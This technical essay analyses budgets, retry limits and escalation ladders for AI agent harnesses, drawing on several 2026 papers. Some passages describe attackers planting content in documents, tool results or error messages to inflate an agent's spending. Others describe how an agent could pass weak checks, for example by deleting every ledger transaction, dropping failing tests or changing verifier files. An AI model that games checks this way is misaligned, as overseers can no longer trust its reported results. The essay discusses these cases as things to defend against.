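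Reserving the cost in advance prevents this. The harness subtracts $3 before it sends each call, so three calls proceed and the other seven wait. When a call finishes at an actual cost of $1, the harness returns the other $2, and another agent may be able to proceed. But money can sit unused while calls are in progress, especially if the estimate is much higher than the usual cost.

If each agent has its own budget, starting more agents raises the amount a session can spend. A parent and eight children with a $5 limit each can spend $45. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex previously had nothing that added up the spending of parallel agents in a session. The harness should charge every child's spending to the parent's budget, so that starting another agent doesn't raise the session's limit.

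A cap on concurrent agents cannot replace a shared budget. *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's forum, includes a Codex configuration that allows two child agents at once. Even with that cap, hundreds of children can run overnight. The post also describes a problem with children inheriting the parent's entire context. If that context holds 100,000 tokens, eight children read a total of 800,000 tokens before doing any work.

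Time limits should also pass from parent to child. In an example from Google, one server has 30 seconds for a request and uses seven before it calls a second server, which gets the remaining 23. The second uses four before it calls a third, which gets 19. If each server had started its own 30-second clock, the third could have kept working after the first had timed out.

The retry budget must not refill unless a person decides to grant more. If a task runner such as Symphony starts ten attempts at an issue, a $5 limit on each attempt allows $50 of spending. Attaching the budget to the issue instead of the attempt prevents this, but the harness has to store the remaining balance somewhere that survives a restart. Renaming a step, replanning or switching to another model should not create a new allowance either.

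### Limits built into frameworks

Agent frameworks often include a limit, usually on steps. OpenAI's Agents SDK limits turns, each of which includes one model call and any tool calls it requests. When a run exceeds the limit, the SDK raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` error, according to OpenAI. The default was ten turns in version 0.6.0, from late 2025, according to Tessl's copy of the documentation. Ten turns will stop most failure loops early, but many coding tasks need more, so developers have good reason to increase the limit.

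LangChain's graph framework, LangGraph, counts "super-steps". Parts of the graph that run in parallel belong to the same super-step, so a super-step that starts fifty model calls counts the same toward the limit as one that starts a single call. LangGraph, too, raises an error at the limit.

LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* explains that an infinite loop usually causes this error, but that complex graphs can reach the limit naturally, and it shows how to raise the limit to 1,000. Raising it can be expensive if the agent is actually stuck in a loop. Because the context grows with every step, a loop that runs ten times as many steps can read about a hundred times as many tokens.

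In both frameworks, the count restarts if the surrounding program catches the error and starts a new execution. The error can also make the user lose finished work. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi reports this for LangGraph, and *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution* reports it for OpenAI's framework.

Neither limit measures spending. Defaults also change between versions, so a team should set its own limits and test what happens when a run reaches them.

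### A budget that has to withstand an attack

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker is trying to run up the bill, whereas most limits assume that failures are accidental. The attacker controls some of what the agent reads, such as documents, tool results and error messages, but cannot change the harness. The tests cover irrelevant text that stays in the context, oversized tool results, and false errors that provoke retries.

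The design is useful even for a team that expects no attack, because its enforcement rules also provide a precise way to track budgets. Before a run starts, the harness loads a fixed graph of subtasks for that type of task. The agent may plan freely within a subtask but cannot add new ones. When the agent finishes a subtask, the harness confirms the result in the business database before the next subtask can receive a budget.

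#### Setting the budget for a subtask

Each subtask receives ordinary tokens once. Retries, restarts and new plans do not bring more. The amount is

*B* = (1 + ε) × max(*Y*, *q*₁)

where *Y* is the estimated demand, *q*₁ is the most that the first call could use, and ε is a margin of 2%.

A subtask needs a larger budget than the number of tokens it normally uses, because the harness reserves the maximum for each call. Suppose a subtask makes three calls with inputs of 10,000, 12,000 and 15,000 tokens, and each call may write up to 16,000 tokens but writes only 1,000. The subtask uses 40,000 tokens in total. Before the third call, however, it has used 24,000 and the harness must reserve another 31,000 (15,000 for input and 16,000 for output), so the subtask needs a budget of 55,000.

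Chen and colleagues estimate the demand from runs without an attack. They take the highest subtask demand in each training task, calculate the 95th percentile of these values, and add a correction based on the errors of similar estimates on held-out tasks.

The correction needs at least 19 training tasks, but one domain had only three. It also treats an incomplete task as having infinite demand, so with banking's 58 training tasks it works only if at most one is incomplete. The agents later solved only about half of the banking test tasks. It is therefore unclear how the budgets for these two domains were set.

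#### The ledger

The harness keeps every token of the overall limit, *H*, in one of five accounts:

*H* = spent + reserved + subtask budgets + unallocated + recovery pool

Tokens can move between accounts, but the total stays the same. The following example has a limit of 500,000 tokens, a tenth of which goes into the recovery pool.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Subtask budgets | Unallocated | Recovery pool |
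|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 450,000 | 50,000 |
| A subtask receives 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 60,000 | 390,000 | 50,000 |
| The harness reserves 28,000 for a call | 0 | 28,000 | 32,000 | 390,000 | 50,000 |
| The call ends after using 13,000 | 13,000 | 0 | 47,000 | 390,000 | 50,000 |
| The harness confirms that the subtask is complete | 13,000 | 0 | 0 | 437,000 | 50,000 |

Every model call goes through four stages:

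1. **Reservation.** The harness calculates the most the call could use and reserves that amount. If the budget cannot cover it, the harness refuses the call.
2. **Dispatch.** The harness records that it is about to send the call, and then sends it.
3. **Settlement.** The harness charges the actual use, even if the call failed, and returns the rest of the reservation.
4. **Verification and release.** The harness checks the result and any side effects before it passes the result to the agent.

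If the outcome of a call is unknown, the harness keeps the reservation and does not resend the call. The same rule protects against duplicate payments.

The harness reserves the maximum that each call could use before making it, so the total cannot exceed *H* as long as the input count is accurate and the provider enforces the output limit. If a call uses more than its reservation, the harness ends the run.

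Tool calls may use no model tokens, so the ledger alone would not have stopped the ledger agent's paid calls if they went to other services. Chen and colleagues set separate limits for each run of 400 tool calls, 100 model calls, 100 steps and 35 minutes.

#### Admission to recovery

Recovery draws only on its own token pool. If it could use ordinary tokens, an attacker could trigger interruptions to get more of them. The whole run shares one pool and is limited to three recovery attempts, with only one active at a time. A successful attempt does not refill the pool or reset the count.

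An interrupted subtask can enter recovery if it has used up its budget, if the harness has detected a loop or repeated errors, or if a transient failure has occurred that is safe to retry. The harness must have observed the problem itself, because an attacker could have written the error message. It then has to meet several conditions:

- It has paused ordinary work and settled the cost of unfinished calls, as far as it can establish it.
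- It has checked the side effects. It may repeat an action that did not happen, must keep one that succeeded, and may not repeat one whose outcome it cannot establish.
- The user's original permissions still cover the action.
- Attempts, recovery tokens and time all remain.
- If the same error keeps returning, there is new evidence that another attempt is safe or could succeed.

The harness then builds a new context from verified facts, and the agent resumes with it. Like a clean restart, this keeps the agent from copying the failed attempt, but it keeps the completed work.

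A small token pool can be hard to use when the harness reserves the maximum for every call. If the pool holds 50,000 tokens, a call with 20,000 input tokens and an output limit of 16,000 needs a reservation of 36,000. If the call uses 21,000, the remaining 29,000 are too few to reserve the same amount for a retry. With the output limit of 32,000 that Chen and colleagues used for one of their models, the first call would need 52,000 tokens and would not fit.

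#### Results

Chen and colleagues tested the design on 127 simulated tasks, mostly in customer service, with two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The comparison agent had the same graph of subtasks and the same limits on steps and time, but no token budgets or recovery pool.

Without an attack, the defence made little difference. Qwen solved 76% of tasks either way and used 0.2% more tokens with the defence. With the defence, DeepSeek solved 86% of tasks instead of 83% and used 1.4% fewer tokens.

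The table shows the results for Qwen when each attack was at its strongest.

| Attack | Average tokens without the defence | Average tokens with it | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text that stays in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| Oversized tool results | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| False errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The savings were by far the largest for oversized tool results. The comparison agent used more than 900,000 tokens per task despite limits on steps and time, which is good evidence that those limits do not control token use. But the tests do not show how much of the saving came from the ledger, because the defence also limits the size of tool results and shortens the context between subtasks.

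DeepSeek showed a similar pattern, with a saving of about 74% on oversized results. At the strongest level of the other two attacks, it solved fewer tasks with the defence than without it.

The saving was only 5% for false errors. The attack produced at most four errors per task and raised the comparison agent's token use from 179,400 to 218,300, so there was little waste to prevent. This test provides almost no evidence about long failure loops, in which an agent might make thousands of calls.

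The recovery pool had a much clearer effect. Averaged over all attack levels, Qwen with recovery solved 58%, 64% and 55% of tasks under the three attacks, compared with 21%, 23% and 31% without it. The version without recovery did worse than no defence under at least two of the attacks, since the undefended agent still solved 57% of tasks with the largest amount of irrelevant text and 43% with the largest number of false errors. A strict budget that only stops the subtask can therefore reduce the number of tasks solved more than the attack itself does.

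On average, runs used between 19% and 39% of their recovery pool, depending on the attack. These averages include runs that never needed recovery, so they do not show that a tenth of the total is enough for the runs that did need it.

The full design suits tasks whose steps a team can list in advance and check in a database, such as changing a flight or refunding an order. It suits the overnight coding agent less well, because nobody knows in advance which subtasks the invoice problem requires, and passing tests are only partial proof that it is solved. The team could still use the ledger and the recovery pool, which do not depend on the graph, with one budget for each issue.

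## Escalation levels as a state machine

A budget limits how much recovery an agent may attempt, but the harness must also decide which recovery measure to try next when one fails. An escalation level is a position in a list of these measures, ordered from least to most disruptive. Programmers were building such lists long before language models existed.

### Supervisors in Erlang

Erlang is a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone systems, and OTP is the set of libraries that comes with it. An Erlang program consists of many small processes. Some are supervisors, which start other processes, watch them and restart any that crash. A supervisor can also supervise other supervisors, so the processes form a tree.

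Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour* gives the rule for passing a failure upwards. If more than *MaxR* restarts occur within *MaxT* seconds, the supervisor terminates all its child processes and then itself. The supervisor above it then either restarts it or terminates itself.

In the documentation's example, a supervisor called `ch_sup` watches one process, `ch3`, with the settings `intensity => 1, period => 5`, which allow one restart within five seconds. If `ch3` crashes, `ch_sup` restarts it. If `ch3` crashes again three seconds later, another restart would exceed the limit, so `ch_sup` does not restart it and the level above has to act. If the second crash comes after ten seconds, `ch_sup` restarts `ch3` again.

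The rule limits the rate of restarts but not their total. The documentation warns that an intensity of 10 with a period of one second allows ten restarts per second forever. Agents are more exposed to this problem because their steps are slow. A step that takes five minutes to fail never exceeds a limit of one restart in five seconds, so the supervisor would restart it twelve times an hour indefinitely.

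Nested restart limits multiply, as nested retry limits do. If two levels each allow ten restarts, a crashing process below them can restart 100 times, so the Erlang/OTP documentation suggests allowing at most three restarts at the top level.

Each higher level of supervision in Erlang restarts a larger part of the program but runs the same code. A larger restart can clear corrupted data that several processes share, but it cannot renew an expired credential or correct a wrong plan. Those failures require higher levels that change more than how much is restarted.

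### A fixed plan of steps

Wei proposes such a ladder in a design called Graph Harness. Before any work starts, a planner writes the whole plan as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps joined by arrows that show dependencies and never form a loop. The planner can be a model, a template or a combination of the two. Each step has a configuration, which covers its action, retry policy and the severity of its side effects. It also has an output contract, a check that its result must pass.

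The harness rejects a plan that contains a cycle, an unreachable step or a step without a check. Once it accepts a plan, the steps and the arrows between them are fixed for the run. Any change to them requires a new version of the plan, so people who investigate a failure afterwards can tell which version governed each action. A separate recovery layer, with its own context, handles failures.

A step normally waits for every step it depends on. A plan can also list alternatives, and the harness then continues as soon as one succeeds and skips the others. For the invoice issue, the planner might list edits to the printing module and the discount module as alternatives. But the printing edit would count as a success because changing the file raises no error, and the harness might then skip the discount edit, which is the correct one, before running any tests. Alternatives of this kind work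 only if each one includes its own test.

### The states of a step

Every step is in one of ten states. Four of them (`executed`, `failed`, `cancelled` and `skipped`) are terminal, so a step that enters one never leaves it. The harness may make only the following transitions.

| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| `pending` | `ready` | The steps it depends on have succeeded |
| `ready` | `running` | The scheduler selects the step |
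| `ready` | `blocked` | An earlier step loses its successful status |
| `ready` | `skipped` | An alternative has succeeded |
| `running` | `executed` | The output passes its check |
| `running` | `failed_retryable` | A transient error occurs and retries remain |
| `running` | `failed` | The plan is invalid or lacks a dependency |
| `running` | `waiting_human` | The side effects need a person's approval |
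| `waiting_human` | `ready` | A person approves |
| `waiting_human` | `cancelled` | A person cancels, or nobody answers in time |
| `blocked` | `pending` | The obstacle disappears |
| `failed_retryable` | `pending` | The harness retries the step |
| `failed_retryable` | `skipped` | An alternative has succeeded |
| `failed_retryable` | `failed` | No retries remain |

A step that exceeds its time limit also goes straight to `failed`. A download tool therefore has to time out before the step does, or the harness will treat a slow server as a permanent failure.

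### Three levels and a counter

The ladder has three levels, each with its own typical causes.

| Level | Typical cause |
|---|---|
| 1. Retry | A network error or timeout |
| 2. Repair | An output that fails its check, or an authentication error |
| 3. Replan | A missing dependency or an invalid plan |

After a failure, a set of rules or a model produces a diagnosis: what happened, the likely cause, the recommended level and a confidence between 0 and 1. Wei forbids the harness to skip a level, even if the diagnosis recommends a higher one. The harness must exhaust retries before it repairs, and repairs before it replans, so that the most expensive and least predictable measure comes last.

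A counter for each step enforces the order. It starts at `pristine` and can move to `retried` and then `patched`. The recovery layer has only three functions:

- **Retry** is available from the start.
- **Repair** requires the step's counter to be at `retried` or higher.
- **Replan** requires the counter of every failed step to be at `patched`.

Ordinary code checks these conditions, so a model cannot get a new plan early by arguing for one.

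However, the counter enforces less than the rule requires. A single retry unlocks repair even if the budget allows five, so the harness can move to repair before it has used up its retries. The counter records whether a repair has taken place but not how many, so the harness could keep repairing the same step. If no step has failed, the condition for replanning holds automatically, so the counter does not stop the planner from repeatedly replacing a working plan.

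### Three failures in one night

Suppose the plan for each overnight issue has five steps (choose a fix, install the packages, edit the code, run the tests and propose the change) and allows two retries per step.

The timeout at the package server fits the design well. The installation step passes through these states:

`pending` → `ready` → `running` → `failed_retryable` → `pending` → `ready` → `running` → `executed`

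Its counter ends at `retried`, and the edit begins as planned.

Wei assigns authentication errors to repair, but the expired credential matches no transition out of `running` because it is neither a transient error nor a flaw in the plan. If the harness puts the step in `failed_retryable`, it first has to retry with the expired credential, which fails. The counter then permits a repair, so the harness can fetch a new credential, if it has permission, and run the step again.

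The harness must attempt the repair while a retry remains, because only a retry returns the step to `pending`. Taken literally, the written rule that both retries be used up first makes repair impossible, because the transition table then moves the step to `failed`, which it can never leave.

If the harness has no permission to renew the credential, a person has to do it. But handing over to a person is not one of the three levels, and in the table a step goes to a person only when its side effects need approval. So the harness can only move on to a new plan, which will need the same credential.

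In the invoice run, the edit to the printing module ends in `executed`, and the test step then fails its check. The mistake is in an earlier step that is already in a terminal state, so retry and repair can affect only the test step. Rerunning the same tests does not help. A repair may change how the step runs its tests, and the easiest way to make it pass is to leave out the failing ones. If the repair does not do this, the tests fail again and the counter reaches `patched`. Only then can the planner write a plan that starts with the discount module.

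The team could combine the edit and the tests in one step so that a repair could change the edit, but the run's record would then show less clearly which part had failed.

### The termination theorem

Wei's main theorem concerns a finite plan without cycles, in which every step has a time limit and a retry budget. It states that every step will reach a terminal state within a bounded time. If step *v* may run for τ_*v* each time and has *b_v* retries, the total time is at most

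Σ τ_*v* (*b_v* + 1) + the time limits for human approval

The reasoning is that each step can run only *b_v* + 1 times, each run is limited, and terminal states are final. For ten steps of up to five minutes with two retries each, the bound is

10 × 5 × 3 = 150 minutes

if the steps run one after another and nobody has to approve anything. Without any failures, the same plan takes at most 50 minutes.

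The published argument is only a sketch, and it has five gaps.

The theorem covers only one version of a plan. Replanning creates a new version, in which every step starts with a full retry budget and a counter at `pristine`, and Wei sets no maximum number of versions. The run could therefore continue forever even if every plan ended on time, which is the failure loop the design is supposed to prevent. The no-skipping rule only slows this loop, by requiring a retry and a repair before each replan.

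**Revisited states.** The proof limits transitions to the number of steps multiplied by the six non-terminal states. That would be correct if a step could leave each state only once, but a retry sends it through the same states again. The package-server example already has seven transitions. With *b* retries, a step can make up to 4(*b* + 1) transitions, or twelve with two retries. The mistake is easy to correct because the number is still finite and the time bound does not depend on it.

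**Repair.** A step in `failed` has no way out, and the time bound includes no repairs.

If the installation fails permanently, the edit that depends on it can never become ready. The edit stays in `pending`, whose only exit leads to `ready`, so the theorem is false even for a two-step plan whose first step fails. The `blocked` state does not help, because a step enters it only when an earlier step loses its successful status, which cannot happen because terminal states are permanent. A harness that waits for every step to finish would therefore wait forever.

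A step that needs approval goes from `running` to `waiting_human`, then to `ready` and back to `running`. The table doesn't record that a person has approved the step, so a literal implementation would request approval again each time. This could repeat indefinitely, because waits use up no retries and only the length of each wait is limited.

### What a corrected version needs

A few additions would close these gaps:

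- a non-terminal state for failures that await recovery, with exits to `pending` after a retry or repair and to `failed` when no measures remain
- a cap on repairs for each step, and a rule on whether a repair restores the step's retries
- a cap on plan versions, and another on the number of steps in each version
- automatic cancellation of every step that depends on a failed one
- a saved record of each approval

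Like a retry budget, these caps apply to the whole task and must not reset when the plan changes. The cap on plan size matters because the planner could replace a failed ten-step plan with a hundred-step one. Without that cap, a limit on the number of plan versions would still ensure that the run ends, but nobody could calculate in advance how long it might take.

With these changes, the worst case for the ten-step plan depends on what the harness may do. The figures apply when every new plan is the same size and the steps run one after another.

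| Permitted recovery | Calculation | Longest running time |
|---|---|---|
| Two retries per step | 10 × 5 × 3 | 150 minutes |
| The same, plus one repair that allows one more attempt | 10 × 5 × 4 | 200 minutes |
| Two retries per step and three replans | 4 × 150 | 600 minutes |
| Two retries, one such repair and three replans | 4 × 200 | 800 minutes |

If each repair restored both retries, the last figure would rise to 1,200 minutes. Planning, pauses between retries and waiting for people add to these times. For example, an approval with an eight-hour limit can add 480 minutes.

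A limit of two hours per issue would stop the run long before it reached any of these bounds, and it guarantees termination without a theorem. The state machine is still useful because it controls the order of the recovery measures and records which ones the harness has tried.

Some other designs from 2026 include the missing caps. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) gives replanning its own budget, alongside budgets for retries, substitute tools, time and cost. *RegenHarness* (2026), a harness for robots, counts each recovery action against both a budget for that action and a total budget.

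### Returning to a finished step

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves termination for a case that Graph Harness deliberately excludes, in which a failed step can send the work back to an earlier, finished step. That step and everything that depends on it then run again. In the invoice run, a failed test could reopen the edit without a new plan. The paper calls this "repair", but "return" is clearer here because a whole stretch of the plan is repeated.

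A return restores the attempts of the steps it reopens, so the number of attempts left can rise as well as fall. The proof therefore tracks two numbers, the returns left and the attempts left. Suppose the ten-step plan allows 30 attempts and three returns, so that the pair starts at (3, 30). Work might reduce it to (3, 12), and a return might then change it to (2, 30). The second number can rise only when the first one falls, and the first never rises, so the run has to end. If step *v* has *m_v* attempts and the run has at most *R* returns, the total number of attempts is at most

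(*R* + 1) × Σ *m_v*

In the example, this is 4 × 30 = 120 attempts, or 600 minutes at five minutes each. Three replans give the same total, because the bound assumes that every return reopens the entire plan. But with returns the plan never changes, so the team can calculate this bound before the run.

The limit on returns has to apply to the whole run. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that with a separate limit for each step, a run could continue forever. This can happen only if the separate limits refill, since otherwise they add up to a finite total, but it is easy to refill them by mistake when a return already resets the step's other counters. Their harness counts returns from its saved log, so a crash cannot reset the count. When they removed this safeguard, the test run never finished.

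They also tested the limit on attempts at a single step, using a scripted worker that fixed one fault per attempt. With a limit of ten attempts and between one and sixteen faults, the number of attempts matched the prediction in all nine cases. This shows that the harness counts attempts correctly, but it doesn't measure how well an agent would recover.

### A run that ends can still be wrong

A run can satisfy a termination theorem even if every step fails. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a loop that used all its attempts on every run and then stopped, as they had proved it would. The agent never did any work, because the harness had withheld a setting that the agent's program needed and each attempt returned empty output.

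Even if every step ends in `executed`, the result may be wrong, because a verifier can accept a bad output. A second theorem in the Graph Harness paper deals with this. Let *p_v* be the probability that an output of step *v* is correct, given that its verifier accepted it. If the verifiers' mistakes are independent, then

Pr(all outputs correct) ≥ Π *p_v*

where Π means that the probabilities for all steps are multiplied together.

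| Reliability of each accepted output | Lower bound for ten steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |

The weakest verifiers affect the bound most. Suppose eight steps have code-based checks that are each 99.9% reliable, and two rely on a model's judgement, which is 90% reliable each time. The bound is then 80%. Raising the two weak verifiers to 95% increases it to about 90%, while making the other eight perfect adds less than one percentage point.

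The independence assumption is doubtful if the same model checks several steps. Without it, the guarantee is only

1 − Σ (1 − *p_v*)

which is 50% for ten steps at 95%. The actual probability may be higher, for instance if the mistakes tend to occur together in the same few runs.

A team also has to make sure that the 1 − *p_v* it uses in the bound is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Wei describes 1 − *p_v* as the probability of a false positive, which a reader could take to mean the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong also depends on how often the agent is right, as in the earlier calculation for weak verifiers. If a verifier accepts all correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, 1% of the outputs it accepts are wrong when the agent is right 90% of the time, and 47% are wrong when the agent is right 10% of the time.

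The bound also leaves out retries, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out. Each retry gives a wrong output another chance to pass. If the agent cannot do a step and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong outputs, one attempt carries a 5% risk that a wrong result is accepted as a success. With three attempts, the risk is 14% if the verifier's mistakes are independent. A large retry budget can therefore make the run less reliable on steps the agent cannot do.

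The theorem assumes that each verifier's reliability is known, but in practice someone has to measure it. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their own checks by damaging correct outputs and counting how many damaged versions the checks still accepted. This exposed 47 faulty checks in a collection that had already passed review. After corrections, the checks accepted none of 209 damaged outputs. But they accepted 23.3% of outputs damaged in new ways, so the earlier result mostly showed that the checks could catch the faults used to improve them.

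The difference matters over a whole plan. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time at each of ten steps and the verifiers accept all correct work. If they also accept 1.8% of wrong outputs, the bound is 98%, but if they accept 23.3%, it falls to 77%. The 1.8% figure is the upper end of the statistical uncertainty for the result of none in 209.

One of the faulty checks, for an agent that had to correct an accounting ledger, required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so the agent could have passed by deleting all the transactions. The prompt prohibited deletions, but the check did not enforce this. The corrected version confirms that the original transactions are still there.

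The same harness stops a run if the agent changes the verifier's files. In the invoice example, this could keep the agent from removing the failing tests during a repair, if the team had put the tests among the protected files.

### The proposed experiment

Graph Harness is still an untested design. Wei estimates that a minimal version would need 3,300 to 6,500 lines of code, compared with 300 to 500 for a simple agent loop. He announced a second paper with a prototype, but nobody appears to have published an implementation yet. The closest later work is the *Bounded Loops* harness, which has public code and extends the theory but uses a different design.

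Some working systems implement parts of the idea. In *CAX-Agent* (2026), a harness for engineering simulations, a model proposes repairs to a failed script, and ordinary code limits it to four attempts.

To find out which parts of Graph Harness are worth having, Wei proposes comparing seven groups.

| Group | How it organises the work | How it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | A strong existing agent with planning prompts and self-review | The model replans as it works |
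| G1 | A simple loop without a planner | The model continues with the error in its context |
| G2 | A loop with a written plan | The model continues or replans |
| G3 | A loop that has to follow its plan | Recovery within the plan's structure |
| G4 | A fixed graph with parallel steps | Retry |
| G5 | The same graph | Retry and repair |
| G6 | The same graph | Retry, repair and replan |

Each group would attempt the same 50 tasks ten times, for a total of 3,500 runs. The tasks cover coding, data analysis and computer operations. All groups would use the same model and tools, with limits such as ten minutes and 100,000 tokens per task. The researchers would record success, time, token use, recovery actions, the number of plan versions and how often runs entered unproductive retry cycles.

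Comparing neighbouring groups should show the benefit of each addition, such as repair (G4 and G5) and replanning (G5 and G6). Wei expects the graph to help most on tasks with nine or more steps and little on tasks of up to three, where its overhead may outweigh the gains.

The protocol needs some changes before it is run. G4 has only retries in the summary but unbounded recovery in the detailed description. If its retries have no limit, comparing it with G5 would mix the effect of repair with that of adding a limit. The tasks also have to produce enough failures of each kind. If only two of the 50 tasks need a new plan, replanning will seem almost worthless, however well it works. Planting known faults, such as an expired credential or a misleading bug report, would solve this.

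The experiment also lacks a group that can use all three measures in any order, so its results could show whether repair and replanning help, but not whether the harness should have to try them in sequence.

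## Fixed order or choice by diagnosis

Wei's ladder starts every failure at the lowest level, so the harness must retry before it can repair and repair before it can replan. A harness could instead diagnose the failure and go straight to the response that fits it. Both designs can work within the same budget.

### Why start with the mildest measure

A retry usually takes little compute and leaves the plan and the finished work unchanged. If it fails, the harness has lost a little time and can still try every other measure. Replanning takes more model calls, may discard hours of sound work and can produce a worse plan than the old one, so Wei saves it for last.

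Starting at the lowest escalation level also protects a run against wrong diagnoses. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), agents have to work out which tool does what while 15% of their actions fail at random. The right response to such a failure is to try the same tool again. Claude Sonnet 5 did so immediately in 72% of cases, but the small open model GPT-OSS 20B never did. It treated random failures as proof that it had misunderstood the tools, so it dropped correct ideas and started exploring again. If the failures were independent, a compulsory retry would have succeeded 85% of the time.

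Written rules misjudge cases too. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of assigning tasks to one of four kinds of handling. A rule that used only each task's labels was right in all 16 cases with accurate labels and wrong in all 10 with missing or misleading ones. A language model that read the task description got all 26 right. The test covered tasks, not failures, and the researchers had built the 10 cases to defeat the rule. But error codes are also labels that can mislead, since a missing permission can cause a "not found" error.

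### When skipping a level pays

Suppose a failure has exactly one cure and the harness tries one measure after another until it finds it. Measure *i* works with probability *p_i* and costs *c_i*, which includes waiting and any work it discards. The expected cost is lowest if the harness takes the measures in order of

*p_i* / *c_i*

from highest to lowest. To see why, compare two neighbouring measures. Trying measure 1 first saves the cost of measure 2 whenever measure 1 works, which is worth *p*₁*c*₂ on average. Trying measure 2 first saves *p*₂*c*₁. Measure 1 should therefore go first if *p*₁/*c*₁ is greater than *p*₂/*c*₂.

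Wei's order follows from this rule when the steps differ more in the time they take than in their probability of success. A diagnosis mainly changes the probabilities. Suppose a retry takes the overnight runner one minute, a repair five, and a new plan forty, mostly in lost work.

| What the harness has learned | Retry works | Repair works | New plan works | Cheapest order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
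| Nothing | 50% | 30% | 20% | Retry, repair, replan |
| The code library answered "credential expired" | 1% | 95% | 4% | Repair, retry, replan |
| The package server timed out, and the classifier thinks it is gone for good | 20% | 5% | 75% | Retry, replan, repair |

For the expired credential, the compulsory retry is almost always wasted. It adds 54 seconds to the expected recovery time, raising it from 6.65 to 7.55 minutes. This delay hardly matters in one run, but retries are a bigger problem if thirty runs share the credential. Some services lock an account after several refused logins, so an administrator could be needed where a simple renewal would have been enough.

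The timeout is the opposite case. The classifier gives a fairly high probability that the plan cannot work, but replanning immediately takes 40.5 minutes on average, compared with 33.25 if the harness retries first. In one case out of five, the server is only busy and a new plan would discard good edits. With these times, the harness should retry before replanning as long as the retry has more than about a 2% chance of success.

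So the compulsory retry loses less than a minute in one example and saves seven in the other. This is a good argument for a fixed order, but only if the retry is quick. If the failed step is a 20-minute build, both a retry and a repair have to run it again, so the retry takes perhaps 20 minutes and the repair 24. The repair should then go first if it is just 1.2 times as likely to work as the retry, rather than five times.

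The calculation also assumes that a failed measure does no harm. A retry changes little in the plan, but it can have serious effects outside it if the failed step was a payment. The test harness in *From Evidence to Action* (2026) retries temporary network errors up to a limit but never automatically retries an action with real consequences. Any escalation ladder that starts with a compulsory retry needs the same exception.

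Wei lets the harness leave a level before that level's limit only when it encounters an error that no patch can fix, and recognising such an error already requires a diagnosis.

### The self-healing orchestrator

Suresh Babu and Agrawal build a whole harness around diagnosis in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*. When something goes wrong, the harness works through five stages:

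1. A monitor picks up a signal, such as a timeout, a rejected argument, two sources that disagree or an action that keeps repeating.
2. A classifier infers the class of failure from the signal and the state of the run.
3. A policy chooses an action that suits the class and that the remaining budget can cover.
4. The harness subtracts the action from the budget, whether or not it worked.
5. A verifier checks the result. If it rejects the result, the rejection becomes a new signal and the cycle starts again.

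The policy is a fixed table, part of which looks like this:

| Inferred failure | Actions |
|---|---|
| Timeout or unavailable tool | Retry after a pause, use an equivalent tool, or plan around it |
| Rejected arguments | Correct the arguments and call again |
| Outdated information | Retrieve it again or ask another source |
| Contradictory evidence | Check an independent source |
| Wrong tool | Replan the current step |
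| Repetition without progress | Stop the loop, then replan from a sound checkpoint or hand over |

This policy still keeps much of the ladder's order. If several actions would suit a failure, it puts the local ones that use few resources ahead of the others, and for a timeout it lists a retry first. The dispute is over whether the harness may start above the lowest level when the evidence points to a higher one.

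### What the fault-injection test found

Suresh Babu and Agrawal wrote 100 synthetic tasks that involve looking up policies, customers or orders and calculating with the results. Simulated tools gave fixed answers, except when the test planted a fault. The seven kinds of fault were timeouts, unavailable tools, malformed outputs, changed data formats, partial responses, outdated information and contradictory evidence. Each method attempted every task at six fault rates, from zero to 0.5 per eligible tool step, with three random seeds, for a total of 1,800 runs per method.

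| Method | Tasks solved | Solved at the two highest fault rates | Tool, model and verifier calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence without recovery | 70.1% | 49.3% | 1.61 |
| Retry only | 94.5% | 86.7% | 2.24 |
| Simulated step-by-step agent loop | 94.1% | 85.7% | 3.63 |
| Full replan after a failure | 93.8% | 85.2% | 3.63 |
| Self-healing | 98.8% | 97.3% | 3.25 |

About 70% of runs met no fault that stopped them, which makes the methods look more alike than they are. The reported shares of recovered runs imply that self-healing recovered about 96% of the runs that failed at first, compared with 81% for retrying and 77% for replanning.

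A second experiment gave the three recovery methods the same number of recovery attempts, at two of the fault rates.

| Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-healing | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Full replan | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Retry only | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

In these figures, diagnosis saves one or two attempts. Self-healing with one attempt did about as well as retrying with two, and self-healing with three did as well as retrying with five. A team whose attempts cost a few cents could allow more retries instead and lose almost nothing. Diagnosis is much more valuable if each attempt takes half an hour or sends something to a customer.

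The researchers also tested the system with parts removed. Success fell from 99.3% to 95.7% without the classifier, and also to 95.7% without the matching of actions to classes. Every other reported figure was the same for these two variants, so they probably ran identical code and count as one result. Removing the verifier saved one call per task without changing the success rate, because these faults nearly always came with a visible sign.

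### Why the test says little about wrong diagnoses

The test uses faults that the classifier's table covers, and the simulated tools produce clean signals for them. Suresh Babu and Agrawal acknowledge that the tasks and faults they created may favor their policy. The main objection to choosing by diagnosis is that the diagnosis may be wrong. The test does not measure how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do, because the diagnosis is nearly always right in it.

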